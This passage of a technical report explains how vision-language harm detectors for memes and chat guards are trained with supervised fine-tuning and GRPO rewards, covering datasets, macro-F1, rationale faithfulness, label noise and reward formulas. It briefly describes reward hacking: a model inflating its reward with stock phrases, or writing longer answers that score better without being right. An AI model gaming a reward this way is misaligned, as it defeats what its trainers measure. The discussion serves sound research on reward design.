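# Training harm-detection models to reason with reinforcement learning, and grounding their rewards in meaning

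## What harm detectors judge, and what grounding and faithfulness mean

A harm detector is a model that labels a piece of content, such as a meme, an advertisement or a message to a chatbot, as harmful or benign. *MuPHI* (Saha, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) discusses an image that shows why this can be hard. It shows two 100-dollar bills coming out of a printer, with the words "look like a million bucks" over the picture. The phrase alone is a compliment on somebody's looks, and the picture alone could illustrate an article about banknotes. Together they suggest counterfeiting and make it seem fun.

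Compositional harm arises from an image and a text together when each is harmless alone. To find it, a detector has to draw an inference from both. In the printer item, it must recognise that the bills are coming out of a printer and that the picture makes the idiom, which normally has nothing to do with cash, refer to actual cash. It also needs the background fact that private citizens may not print money.

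In a simpler example from *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz and colleagues, 2020), "Love the way you smell today" is unkind over a photograph of a skunk and friendly over a photograph of roses. A model that reads only the words must classify both memes the same way, so it gets one of them wrong. Such near-duplicates make up 40% of the test memes. Half of the test memes are hateful, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. A text-only model reached 62.8%, the best model with access to both image and text reached 69.5%, and trained human annotators reached 84.7%. The image therefore added little to the accuracy of models in 2020.

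*BLM-Guard* (2026) describes a detector that checks short video advertisements against a platform's policies. It takes the video frames, the transcribed speech and a list of the policies. For each policy, it outputs a decision on whether the advertisement violates that policy, with a chain of reasoning that goes from the scenario to the type of violation, the matching rule and the decision.

In chat systems the detector is usually called a guard, and it screens the user's request, the model's answer or both. According to *SingGuard* (2026), the risk can lie in the request, the answer or the way image and text combine across them. A single word can make a request unsafe. In an example from *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* (2026), a user shows a protective railing at the edge of a drop and asks about where to stand. The question is safe with the word "behind" and unsafe with "beyond".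 *ContraSafe-VL* (2026) gives the example of a request for help planning an event, which looks ordinary without the attached picture of an urban riot. It also describes the opposite mistake, in which a model reads too much into a sensitive-looking picture that is irrelevant to the request.

### Verdicts, rationales and two ways of training

The detectors in this report are vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text as input and write text. A detector can write only its final label, the verdict, or it can first write a rationale, which explains what the item shows and means. Mei, Sun and colleagues (2025) call the second approach "Explain-then-Detect" in *ExPO-HM*.

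There are two arguments for asking for a rationale. The first is that people need it. Mei and colleagues cite research finding that human moderators work more efficiently when they know what type of attack a meme contains and why the system flagged it. The second is that reasoning first should make the verdict more accurate, but the evidence for this is mixed. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) presents a two-billion-parameter guard that writes no rationale. On a standard benchmark, it detected harmful responses better than a three-billion-parameter reasoning guard, at roughly 150 times lower cost. When the researchers had the reasoning guard write its reasoning again, the verdict almost never changed. These results apply to small guards that screen responses, and they don't address moderators' need for a reason.

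Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce given target outputs. For an input $x$ (image and prompt) and a target text $y^*$, it minimises

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid y^*_{<t}, x),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives to each next token (a word or piece of a word) of the target. If the target is a single token for "harmful" and the model gives it a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69; at 0.9 it is 0.11. The target can also be a whole rationale, and then the model learns to reproduce that wording token by token.

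Learning from a reward requires a way to score explanations, but not an ideal explanation written in advance. The model writes several complete answers, called rollouts, to the same item, and a program scores each one. Training then makes higher-scoring answers more likely and lower-scoring ones less likely. Most of the work on harm detectors uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each rollout's score with the average for its group.

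### The datasets and the usual measure

Four datasets recur in this work.

- Facebook Hateful Memes (FHM), from Kiela and colleagues, holds 10,000 memes that annotators rebuilt on licensed stock photographs, with the near-twins described above.
- Harm-C holds 3,544 memes about COVID-19 that Pramanick, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *MOMENTA*, collected from the web and labelled for harm.
- Harm-P, from the same work, holds 3,552 memes about US politics.
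- MuPHI, from Saha and colleagues, holds 659 harmful and 971 benign image-text pairs, and its harm is meant to follow from the pair itself, without knowledge of a particular event or television show.

"Harmful" and "hateful" are different labels, so a detector that learns one perfectly can still make errors when tested on a dataset that uses the other. FHM counts a meme as hateful if it attacks people for characteristics such as race, religion or disability, and it explicitly permits attacks on famous individuals on other grounds. For Harm-P, Pramanick and colleagues define a harmful meme as one with the potential to harm an individual, an organisation, a community or society, and they include defamation. A meme that smears a politician over an invented scandal is therefore harmful under Harm-P's definition but not hateful under FHM's.

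Researchers mostly report macro-F1. For each class, F1 combines precision (of the items that received this label, the share that deserved it) with recall (of the items that deserved it, the share that received it). In counts,

$$F1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN},$$

where $TP$ is the number of items that rightly received the label, $FP$ the number that wrongly received it and $FN$ the number that should have received it and did not. Macro-F1 is the plain average over the classes, so a small class counts as much as a large one.

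The Harm-C test set shows why macro-F1 is useful. It has 230 harmless memes and 124 harmful ones (21 "very" and 103 "partially"). A detector that always answers "harmless" has an accuracy of 65%. Its F1 is 0.79 for the harmless class and 0 for the harmful class, so its macro-F1 is 0.39. A detector that catches 80 of the harmful memes and wrongly flags 40 harmless ones has an accuracy of 76%. Its F1 is 0.82 for the harmless class and 0.66 for the harmful class, so its macro-F1 is 0.74. The gap between the two detectors is about three times as large in macro-F1 as in accuracy. Papers often multiply macro-F1 by 100. On a test set that is half harmful and half harmless, a detector that gives every item the same label scores 33.3, so a result close to that number can be a sign that the detector has stopped distinguishing between the classes.

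### Three properties of a rationale

Macro-F1 depends only on the verdicts. Rationales can be judged on three separate properties. A rationale is plausible if it convinces a reader. It is grounded if its claims are true of the image and text and support its interpretation of what the two mean together. It is faithful if it states what led the model to its verdict.

Saha and colleagues report a rationale for the printer item that is plausible but not grounded. A VLM they had fine-tuned on written rationales correctly described the printer, the two bills and the words, but then interpreted the combination as a message of "financial empowerment" and classified it as benign. The rationale is fluent and describes the picture accurately, but it omits the counterfeiting.

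That verdict was wrong, so comparing it with the label reveals the mistake. The invented rationales in the following table, however, all end in the correct verdict, harmful. The second column specifies what determined the verdict inside the model, which an outsider would not normally know.

| Rationale | What settled the verdict | Plausible | Grounded | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The printer is turning out 100-dollar bills. With this caption, the picture offers counterfeiting as a way to look rich." | Printer, bills and caption, read together | Yes | Yes | Yes |
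| "The printer is turning out 100-dollar bills. With this caption, the picture offers counterfeiting as a way to look rich." | Banknotes, which mostly came with the label "harmful" in training | Yes | Yes | No |
| "A masked man is stuffing the printed bills into a bag, so the caption cheers on a crime." | The man, whom the model wrongly took to be there | Yes, to someone without the image | No | Yes |
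| "There are banknotes, and pictures of banknotes are harmful." | Banknotes | No | No | Yes |
| "Printer, bills, caption: fake money as glamour." | Printer, bills and caption, read together | No, too clipped | Yes | Yes |

In the masked man example, the verdict is correct but rests on an invented detail. Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in VLMs trained to reason, which they report in *Journey Before Destination*. Some chains described things that were not in the image and still reached the right answer, while others described the image correctly and then went wrong. Final accuracy did not track how often the chains contained such inventions. The paper calls a chain's agreement with the image "visual faithfulness". The name can confuse readers, because such agreement is one part of grounding and is separate from whether the chain produced the answer. The paper applies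 the term only to the steps that describe the image, not to the inferences, so the "financial empowerment" rationale would pass.

The counterfeiting rationale appears in the table twice, word for word, but is faithful only once, so reading it cannot distinguish the two cases. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) makes the general point that, in vision-language tasks, an objectively correct explanation may still be unfaithful if the model reached the same conclusion by another route. Changing the item can help. Putting the same caption over a wallet with two 100-dollar bills in it makes the joke harmless. A detector that relied on the banknotes will still answer "harmful", while one that read the caption and picture together should change its verdict. A changed verdict proves only that the printer mattered to the model, and the written rationale may have had no part in it.

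*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) is the standard reference for the distinction between plausible and faithful explanations. It argues that human raters measure plausibility and cannot measure faithfulness, because they would already have to know how the model decided, and then they would not need the explanation. Showing that people work better with the explanations does not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its output is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn which outputs to trust and do better at their task, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the system decided. A moderation team therefore needs separate tests for whether a rationale is useful and whether it is faithful.

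Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation approximates what the model did and must leave something out, so one can nearly always find an input on which it fails. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for a given task and given inputs. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers have to rely on proxies because nobody can observe the decision process directly. Each proxy makes its own assumptions, and different proxies may capture different aspects of faithfulness.

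### What a program can check

Checking a verdict takes one line of code. Saha and colleagues search the model's output for the last place where the verdict marker precedes the word "harmful" or "benign", and compare that word with the label. The label is a human judgement, and annotators sometimes disagree. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when annotators always agree, was about 0.68 for the labels in each of FHM, Harm-C and Harm-P. But once the label exists, a program can automatically check a million rollouts against it.

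Rationales have no comparable check. All five in the table end in "harmful", so a reward based only on the verdict gives the rationale about the masked man as much credit as the one about counterfeiting. Human-written rationales to compare them with are scarce, and Mei and colleagues knew of only one open dataset of them for hateful memes. They add that people's judgements of such explanations are subjective, which leaves no reliable model to score them. A program that could decide whether the printer and the caption really mean counterfeiting would have to see the bills and know both the idiom and the law, so it would already have to be a good harm detector.

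So a reward for the rationale has to measure something easier to check that tends to accompany a correct reading, such as the presence of certain words or the approval of another model. Training reinforces whatever raises the reward, so if a model can raise its score by writing "the image and the text together imply" before any conclusion, it may learn to do that. This is an example of reward hacking, which means raising the reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure.

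## Preparing labels, rationales and a starting model

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that a model already gives some of the time. If all eight rollouts for the printer item call it benign, they all get the same reward for the verdict, and the model learns nothing from that reward about the item. So before applying any reward, researchers collect labelled items, sometimes produce written rationales for them, and usually give the model a round of supervised training, called the warm start.

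The warm start can make a large difference, depending on the model. In the first version of their paper, Saha and colleagues applied GRPO directly to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open VLM with seven billion parameters, and it reached a macro-F1 of 79.5 on MuPHI. When they fine-tuned the model on labels before GRPO, it reached 90.2. The same warm start made almost no difference for LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older open model, which scored 78.5 without it and 79.1 with it.

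### Building MuPHI

MuPHI was built from an earlier text dataset, Multimodal Pragmatic Unsafe Prompts, which contains 1,400 pairs of an image description and a caption written to test the safeguards of image generators. Each half of a pair is harmless alone, but together they amount to hate speech, physical harm, pornography or fraud. The public dataset had no finished images and no benign items, so Saha and colleagues had to make both.

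The researchers first used a language model to remove 111 descriptions that were too abstract to draw, such as "a person with dementia". An image generator then drew the remaining 1,289 scenes. At first it also drew the captions, but many were misspelt or illegible, so they generated the pictures without words and added the captions with ordinary image-editing code.

For the benign items, they kept the picture and changed the words. A commercial image model did this well but cost too much to use for the whole dataset, so an open VLM proposed ten short positive phrases for each scene, annotators picked one that fitted, and the same code put it on the picture. In one pair showing a person eating with chopsticks, the caption "strange food tastes" makes the item a jibe at East Asian food, while "lunch break" makes it an ordinary scene.

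Two annotators reviewed every candidate and marked it "keep" or "revise". They could object to a badly placed caption, a poor image, a lack of real harm, an ambiguous combination or a reading that depended too much on personal or cultural judgement. The researchers also dropped very explicit images. The current dataset has 659 harmful pairs, up from 623 in the first version, and the same 971 benign pairs.

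Saha and colleagues balance the classes at 659 items each and set aside 96 items for testing, 48 benign and 12 from each category of harm. Each test item is therefore worth about one percentage point of accuracy. For a detector that gets 90% right, the margin from sampling error alone is about six points either way. Fraud, the printer's category, is also scarce. The first version counted only 32 fraud items, and the test set uses 12.

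Because the two members of a pair share a picture, a model that uses only the picture must get one of them wrong. The pairs are less effective against a model that uses only the caption. The prompt for the benign phrases specified an uplifting tone and, where the scene showed something illegal, words that condemned it. A caption that warns against forgery is easy to tell from "look like a million bucks" without the picture, so a detector could do well on MuPHI partly by learning the tone of the benign captions. FHM also has pairs that put the same words over different pictures, and a model that uses only the caption must get one member of each of those pairs wrong.

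### Rationales that argue for a known label

Every MuPHI item also has a rationale, and models wrote nearly all of them. Three VLMs from different developers each received the image, the correct label and, for harmful items, the category of harm. They were told to "reason strictly in favour of the provided label" and to express no doubt about it. The pipeline discarded any rationale that ended in the wrong label. A fourth, larger VLM then merged the remaining rationales for each item into a single text, on average 115 words long. Saha and colleagues call these 1,630 texts "silver" rationales. Two annotators corrected the rationales for a balanced subset of 330 items to produce the "gold" ones.

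Because the label is supplied, the label-first pipeline can produce a rationale for every item in any labelled dataset. Letting a strong model judge each item freely, and keeping only the rationales that reach the correct verdict, would leave gaps. Saha and colleagues found that GPT-5.5, which had no training on MuPHI, recognised only 35 of the 48 harmful test items. At that rate, more than a quarter of the harmful items would have no rationale, and they would be the ones whose harm is hardest to infer.

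The training text may justify an answer that its writer already had. A detector has to infer counterfeiting from the printer and the caption without being given the answer. A writer given the label "harmful, fraud" can name counterfeiting at once and skip the inference that makes the item difficult. Checking the final label doesn't prevent this, because the check only catches a writer that disobeyed its instructions. If the label is wrong, the pipeline produces a confident argument for the wrong answer.

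The annotators found that some silver rationales overinterpreted social issues, some contained invented demographic details that the image barely supported, and a few misinterpreted the caption or picture. Invented demographic details are to be expected when a model has to name a victim even if none is apparent.

Saha and colleagues nevertheless report high quality scores. The two annotators' texts had an average similarity of 0.86 on one measure and 0.88 on another, and a GPT model rated the silver rationales above 9 out of 10 for closeness to the gold ones. These scores are weaker evidence of quality than they seem, because the texts were not written independently. Both annotators edited a model-written draft, so their versions would share most of their wording even if they disagreed about the decisive clause. The gold texts also began as drafts from the pipeline that wrote the silver ones,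 which accounts for some of their similarity.

### Starting from labels or from rationales

Saha and colleagues compared two kinds of supervised training on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. In label-only training, the model learns to answer with a single token, 1 for harmful or 0 for benign. In the other, it learns to write the silver rationale and then the verdict. For the three older datasets, the researchers generated rationales in a similar way. The scores are macro-F1 on the test set of the dataset the model trained on.

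| Training | MuPHI | FHM | Harm-C | Harm-P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.6 | 53.0 | 34.7 | 43.3 |
| Labels only | 90.0 | 60.4 | 74.2 | 66.0 |
| Labels and rationales | 78.4 | 61.9 | 38.3 | 54.3 |

These figures come from the paper's table. Its text gives different label-only scores (88.4 on MuPHI, 78.0 on Harm-C and 74.5 on Harm-P), but training on labels alone scores higher on all three datasets with either set of numbers. The result on FHM is less clear. Training with rationales scores 1.5 points higher in the table, but its score varied by more than that between training runs. The first version of the paper also reported a label-only score of 73.7 on FHM, which would put label-only training about 12 points ahead.

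According to the first version, the model that learned from rationales had an accuracy of 42.3% on Harm-C, well below the 65% a detector would get by always answering "harmless". The model misclassified about 204 of the 354 memes. Only 124 of the memes are harmful, so at least 80 of the errors must be false alarms. The untrained model did slightly better (44.8 macro-F1) when the researchers prompted it to reason step by step.

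A model trained on rationales produced the "financial empowerment" rationale for the printer item, described in the previous section. The rationale's reading that the combination "creates a visual metaphor suggesting that the user can print out money" is nearly right. MuPHI's gold rationale for a very similar picture, captioned "make quick cash", states that the scene "explicitly promotes the illegal and fraudulent act of counterfeiting money". The failed rationale has the same structure and tone, and lacks only the key inference that printing money is a crime.

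Saha and colleagues explain this by what supervised training rewards. For an input $x$, a rationale $r$ and a verdict $y$, the loss splits into two parts:

$$-\log \pi_\theta(r, y \mid x) = -\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, r).$$

The second part, the loss on the verdict, is close to zero almost from the start because the rationale before it already supports that verdict. The decision therefore falls in the first part, on the few words that establish one reading, and the loss on those words is added to the loss on all the others. Suppose a rationale has 150 tokens, and the model gives 149 of them a probability of 0.9 each but gives 0.05 to the token that begins "counterfeiting". The 149 routine tokens add 15.7 to the loss and the decisive one adds 3.0, which is 16% of the total, whereas in label-only training the decision makes up the whole loss.

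Ratings of the rationales fit this account, though weakly. They suggest that training on rationales made the detector better at describing the picture but, if anything, worse at interpreting it. In the first version of the paper, a GPT model compared each detector's rationales with the gold ones. The detector trained on rationales identified the main visual evidence in 95 of 96 items, compared with 90 for the detector trained only on labels. But it identified why the item was harmful or benign in only 69 items, compared with 74 for the label-only detector.

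Saha and colleagues therefore use the label-only model as their warm start. This phase doesn't train the model to write rationales, so it has to rely on its general ability to write them when GRPO begins. Training also leaves the image-processing part of the model unchanged, so the warm start can only improve how the model uses the visual information it already extracts. A high score after label-only training can come from patterns specific to one dataset, so it doesn't prove understanding. A label-only detector trained on FHM does much worse on Harm-C and Harm-P.

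### A larger corpus with the opposite result

Rationales helped in *GuardReasoner-VL* (Liu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), which trained a guard for chat systems on 123,096 samples, about 93 times as many as in MuPHI's balanced set. Of these, 63,799 are text only, 13,267 are images and 46,030 combine text with an image. The images include memes from FHM, so FHM can't be an independent test of this guard.

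GPT-4o wrote the reasoning, about five steps per sample. It too received the correct labels, and was instructed to match them but not to mention having them, so the reasoning reads as though GPT-4o had worked out the answer itself.

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned models with three and seven billion parameters on this corpus, once with the reasoning and once without. The models trained with the reasoning were better on average at detecting harmful requests and harmful responses.

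The quality of GPT-4o's writing alone is unlikely to explain the difference from MuPHI, because GPT-4o rationales lowered scores in a study of memes described below. The size of the dataset may matter, because 123,000 examples include each kind of inference many times in many wordings. The task also differs, since text-only requests carry about half the weight in the average for harmful requests, and a request for instructions to hurt somebody needs less interpretation than a picture of a printer. The result is good evidence that reasoning data helps a general-purpose guard, but weak evidence that it helps detect compositional harm.

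Liu and colleagues also prepared a harder set for reinforcement learning. They ran the fine-tuned model on the whole corpus four times and kept the samples it got wrong every time. They then made new samples by combining pairs of existing ones, joining their texts and merging their images, and labelled the result harmful if either original was harmful. These combinations make up 20% of the roughly 12,000 samples for reinforcement learning. Training on them teaches a guard to find harmful content among harmless content, but can't teach it to detect compositional harm, because the rule labels two harmless parts as harmless whatever they mean together.

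### Teaching background knowledge first

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learn Before You Judge*, tested whether the problem comes from the rationales or from having the model learn to explain and to decide at the same time. Their method, ProKDA, separates learning to explain from learning to decide.

The method first collects background knowledge for each training meme. GPT-4o receives the meme, its label and the group under attack, and writes one or two search queries for Wikipedia. It then uses the results to answer three questions: what the text conveys, what the picture conveys, and what they convey together. The method then trains a smaller VLM in three stages. First, the VLM learns to write the annotation and background text. Second, it learns to answer only "yes" or "no" to whether a meme is hateful. The third stage uses Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model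 to prefer one answer over another, to make the VLM prefer the correct label over its opposite. This stage uses only memes on which the model was unsure.

Xu and colleagues report these macro-F1 scores on FHM for two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL:

| Training | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 60.2 |
| Background text and label in one answer | 65.2 | 70.9 |
| Labels only | 71.1 | 75.2 |
| Background stage only | 68.4 | 74.6 |
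| Background, then labels | 76.0 | 81.8 |
| Labels, then DPO | 75.8 | 80.3 |
| Background, then labels, then DPO | 80.2 | 83.4 |

In the second row, the model writes an explanation and then a verdict, which is the usual arrangement. This scores below label-only training at both sizes, as it also did on a dataset of misogynous memes and on one about the LGBTQ+ Pride movement. These results support the finding on MuPHI, using different rationales and mostly different memes.

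But the same background text raised the 7B model from 75.2 to 81.8 when it came in a separate stage before the labels. With DPO at the end, the gain from the background stage was smaller, from 80.3 to 83.4. So text from a writer that knew the label can be useful, even though it hurt performance in the usual arrangement. Xu and colleagues conclude that explaining and deciding interfere with each other when a model learns both at once. Extra training could also explain the result, because each stage runs through the data three times and the two-stage model therefore had twice as much training as the label-only model. A label-only run of the same total length would help separate these explanations.

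The background stage may also help by supplying facts needed to understand many FHM memes. MuPHI is meant to avoid examples that require such facts. A model can't interpret a meme about the Holocaust if it doesn't connect the word with the event. Background can also come from sources other than Wikipedia. For example, Mei and colleagues use a policy manual for the warm start of ExPO-HM.

ProKDA gets its best scores by answering "yes" or "no" without writing an explanation first. To get an explanation, the researchers use a separate prompt that asks whether the meme is hateful and, if so, how image and text convey the hate. Human raters' average score for persuasiveness rose from 2.39 to 4.06 out of 5. These ratings measure how plausible the explanations are, but the explanations had no part in the verdicts behind the scores in the table.

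### Disputed labels

All of these methods take the label as correct, and so does any later reward for the verdict. On FHM, that assumption fails fairly often, as the annotators' kappa of about 0.68 indicates. If each annotator calls half of the memes hateful, two of them would agree on 50% by chance, and a kappa of 0.68 means that they agree on 84%:

$$\kappa = \frac{0.84 - 0.50}{1 - 0.50} = 0.68.$$

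Roughly one meme in six would then get a different label from a different annotator.

Xu and colleagues describe FHM memes that ProKDA still got wrong and that they say human annotators might misjudge too. In one, two people make "vegetable soup" in a kitchen. It is labeled hateful because the people appear to have intellectual disabilities and "vegetable" is a slur for them. In another, a person appears with the words "potato is my favorite color of the alphabet", which mock that person's intelligence and, in the researchers' reading, people with intellectual disabilities. A reasonable person could miss the attack in either meme. A pipeline that prompts a VLM to explain why such a meme is hateful will get an explanation regardless, and that explanation may rest on a guess that someone pictured has a disability.

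Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse because it rewards answers that match a wrong label. Suppose a harmless meme is mislabeled "hateful" and six of eight rollouts correctly call it benign. The other two match the label, so they receive the higher reward. Training then makes answers like theirs more likely, including their rationales, which must have described hate that wasn't there.

Selecting hard examples concentrates labelling mistakes. Suppose 50 of 1,000 items have wrong labels, and a good model contradicts the label every time on 5% of the correctly labelled items and 90% of the mislabelled ones. Keeping only the items where the model always contradicts the label leaves about 48 hard items and 45 mislabelled ones, so the share of wrong labels rises from 5% to nearly half. Liu and colleagues use this kind of rule to select their samples for reinforcement learning. ProKDA's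 last stage selects memes that the model is unsure about, which are likely to include many that people dispute.

Disputed labels also make high scores hard to interpret. ProKDA's accuracy on FHM is 83.5%, and trained human annotators reached 84.7%. If a detector scores much higher than the annotators, it may be reading memes better than people do, or it may have learned the habits of the particular people who labelled the dataset, and we can't tell which from its accuracy on FHM.

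MuPHI avoids part of this problem because its annotators could reject items whose harm seemed too subjective or culture-dependent. This probably makes its labels more reliable, so a reward based on them is less likely to penalize a correct reading. But a detector trained on MuPHI gets little practice with disputed cases, which a moderation team still has to decide.

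## Rewarding the verdict

The simplest reward is an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the verdict matches the label. A rollout gets +1 if its verdict matches and −1 if it doesn't.

GRPO uses these scores to update the model. The AI company DeepSeek introduced it in 2024 to train a model for mathematics. An earlier method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network, called a critic, to predict how well an answer will score. GRPO avoids the extra computation of a critic by comparing each answer's score with the scores of other answers to the same item.

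### One GRPO update, step by step

The model first writes a group of $G$ answers to one item. *MemeLogos* (2026), for example, describes a meme detector that samples a group of reasoning trajectories for each meme, each ending in its own verdict. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), GRPO often uses far more samples per input than other methods, because a score is meaningful only relative to the others in its group. Liu and colleagues use 16 samples per input.

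A program then gives each answer a reward $r_i$, subtracts the group's mean $\mu$ and divides by its standard deviation $\sigma$. The result is the answer's advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

Suppose the model writes eight rollouts for the printer item, and six call it harmful while two call it benign. The rewards are six times +1 and twice −1, so the mean is 0.5. The right answers lie 0.5 above the mean and the wrong ones 1.5 below it. The standard deviation is

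$$\sqrt{\frac{6 \times 0.5^2 + 2 \times 1.5^2}{8}} = 0.87,$$

which gives an advantage of +0.58 for each right answer and −1.73 for each wrong one. Some software divides by seven instead of eight inside the root, and the advantages are then +0.54 and −1.62. *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention among the things that affect the estimate, along with the size of the group and the variety of its rewards.

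| Right answers out of eight | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none wrong |

The advantages depend only on the share of right answers. If that share is $p$, a right answer gets an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and a wrong one gets $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. Rewards of 1 and 0, which *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) uses, therefore lead to the same advantages as +1 and −1.

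The rarer outcome in a group gets the larger advantage, which helps when one rollout in eight finds a harm that the others missed but hurts when the label is wrong. For the earlier harmless meme mislabelled "hateful", the two rollouts that describe nonexistent hate get +1.73 each, and the six correct ones get −0.58 each. Dividing by the standard deviation also gives lopsided groups more weight. In a group split seven to one, it raises the sum of the advantages' absolute values from 44% to 66% of the sum in an evenly split group.

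If all eight rollouts are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.

For this reason, the choice of items matters. In *GuardReasoner-Omni*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a guard for text, images, video and audio, and kept only items on which the starting model gave the right verdicts some of the time. This rule also discards mislabelled items if the model contradicts the label every time. In *GuardReasoner-VL*, Liu and colleagues instead selected items that the starting model got wrong four times out of four. Such an item can still be useful with 16 rollouts. If the model is right 10% of the time, there is an 81% chance that at least one of the 16 is right. If it is right 1% of the time, the chance is 15%, so in most of these groups every rollout has zero advantage.

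The last step changes the model. Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, so the words of the rationale share whatever the verdict earned. GRPO then maximises

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big)\right] - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{ref}).$$

Here $|o_i|$ is the number of tokens in rollout $i$, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability that the updated model gives to token $t$ divided by the probability it had when the model wrote the rollout. Clipping removes any incentive to move this ratio more than $\epsilon$ away from 1. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, if a token in a right answer had a probability of 0.30, the objective stops improving once that probability reaches 0.36. If the token was in a wrong answer, the objective stops improving once the probability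 falls to 0.24. Clipping is necessary because training reuses rollouts. Liu and colleagues collect rollouts in batches of 512 and update the model in batches of 256, so the second update uses answers from a slightly out-of-date model.

The final term penalises drift from a reference model $\pi_{ref}$, usually the model from the warm start. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{KL}$ measures how far apart two probability distributions are. If the reference model gives "harmful" and "benign" 0.5 each, a model that gives them 0.6 and 0.4 has a divergence of 0.02, and one that gives them 0.9 and 0.1 has a divergence of 0.37. *Tricks or Traps* (2025) points out that GRPO puts this penalty in the loss rather than the reward, so it doesn't enter the group's mean or standard deviation.

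Liu and colleagues leave out the KL penalty to constrain the model less, and they shrink the clipping range $\epsilon$ during training to allow exploration early and finer changes later. Their formula multiplies $\epsilon$ by a new factor below one at every step, so in a run of 100 steps it would fall from 0.2 to 0.11 by the tenth step and to 0.02 by the twentieth.

### Format and length terms

The program can only score a verdict that it can find, so a format reward checks whether the model put its reasoning between one pair of markers and its verdict between another. In both GuardReasoner systems, the format check multiplies the credit for the verdicts by 1 or 0, so a correct verdict in the wrong place earns no credit. The check ensures that the model writes something as its reasoning, but a meaningless string would pass.

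GuardReasoner-VL gives two verdicts, one on the user's request and one on the chat model's response, and each is worth half a point. This gives a score $s$ of 0, 0.5 or 1. Liu and colleagues then add the length of the reasoning:

$$r = \frac{s - 1}{\min(l, \beta)^2},$$

where $l$ is the length scaled to between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ here is a cap on the length that counts (not the KL coefficient). If both verdicts are right, the reward is 0 at any length. If one is right, it is −2 at half the maximum length and −0.5 at the full length. The idea is that a model that gets an item wrong should reason for longer.

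But the model can also raise its score by writing more without getting anything right. With $\beta = 1$, a full-length answer with both verdicts wrong scores −1, while a half-length answer with one verdict right scores −2. In training, the seven-billion-parameter model wrote longer answers as its reward rose. Liu and colleagues also trained an economical version with $\beta = 1/6$, in which text beyond a sixth of the maximum length adds nothing to the reward. It used about 13% fewer tokens, and its average F1 fell from 77.7 to 77.3 at three billion parameters and from 78.3 to 77.2 at seven billion.

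Zhu and colleagues treat length differently in GuardReasoner-Omni, which also gives half a point for each of two verdicts. They subtract a penalty for long answers, but only if both verdicts are right:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 - \beta \tanh\!\left(\dfrac{\max(0,\, L - L_{target})}{L_{target}}\right) & \text{if both verdicts are right,} \\ 0.5 & \text{if one is right,} \\ 0 & \text{if neither is right or the format is wrong.} \end{cases}$$

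$L$ is the number of tokens and $\beta$ is the largest possible penalty. With a target of 200 tokens and a $\beta$ of 0.2 (values chosen for illustration), a right answer scores 1 at 200 tokens and 0.91 at 300. As long as $\beta$ is below 0.5, a fully right answer of any length scores higher than a half-right one, so this reward avoids the odd ranking in GuardReasoner-VL. In groups where every rollout is right, rewards differ only because of length, and dividing by the standard deviation magnifies those differences.

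Plain GRPO also tends to lengthen answers on its own. *OR Else* credits the work on a variant called Dr. GRPO with identifying this bias. The objective averages over the tokens of each rollout, so a wrong answer's advantage of −1.73 becomes −0.017 per token if the answer has 100 tokens, but only −0.006 if it has 300. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones.

### Weighting by class

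An outcome reward can also favour the more common label. *A Multimodal Framework for the Detection of Hateful Memes* (2020) reports that 36% of the FHM training memes are hateful and 64% are not. If a model can't distinguish the two classes, the reward favours "benign" on 64 of every 100 memes and "hateful" on 36. If the model ends up always answering "benign", all rollouts in each group get the same reward, every advantage is zero, and the outcome reward can't correct the model.

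The 2020 system handled the class imbalance in supervised training by giving errors on hateful memes more weight in the loss. *DR-HM* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to reinforcement learning. Its algorithm, Adaptive GRPO, weights the reward by the class ratio and uses dynamic coefficients for the KL penalty.

The effect of a class weight depends on where it enters the calculation. To balance the classes on FHM, one could weight hateful memes by 0.5/0.36 = 1.39 and benign ones by 0.5/0.64 = 0.78. In plain GRPO, multiplying an outcome reward by these weights would have no effect. All rollouts in a group belong to the same meme and so have the same weight, which cancels when each reward's distance from the mean is divided by the standard deviation. With six right answers out of eight, the advantages are +0.58 and −1.73 whether the rewards are ±1 or ±1.39. A class weight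 only works if it is applied after this division, if the algorithm doesn't divide by the standard deviation, or if the reward also has unweighted terms.

### Gains over supervised training

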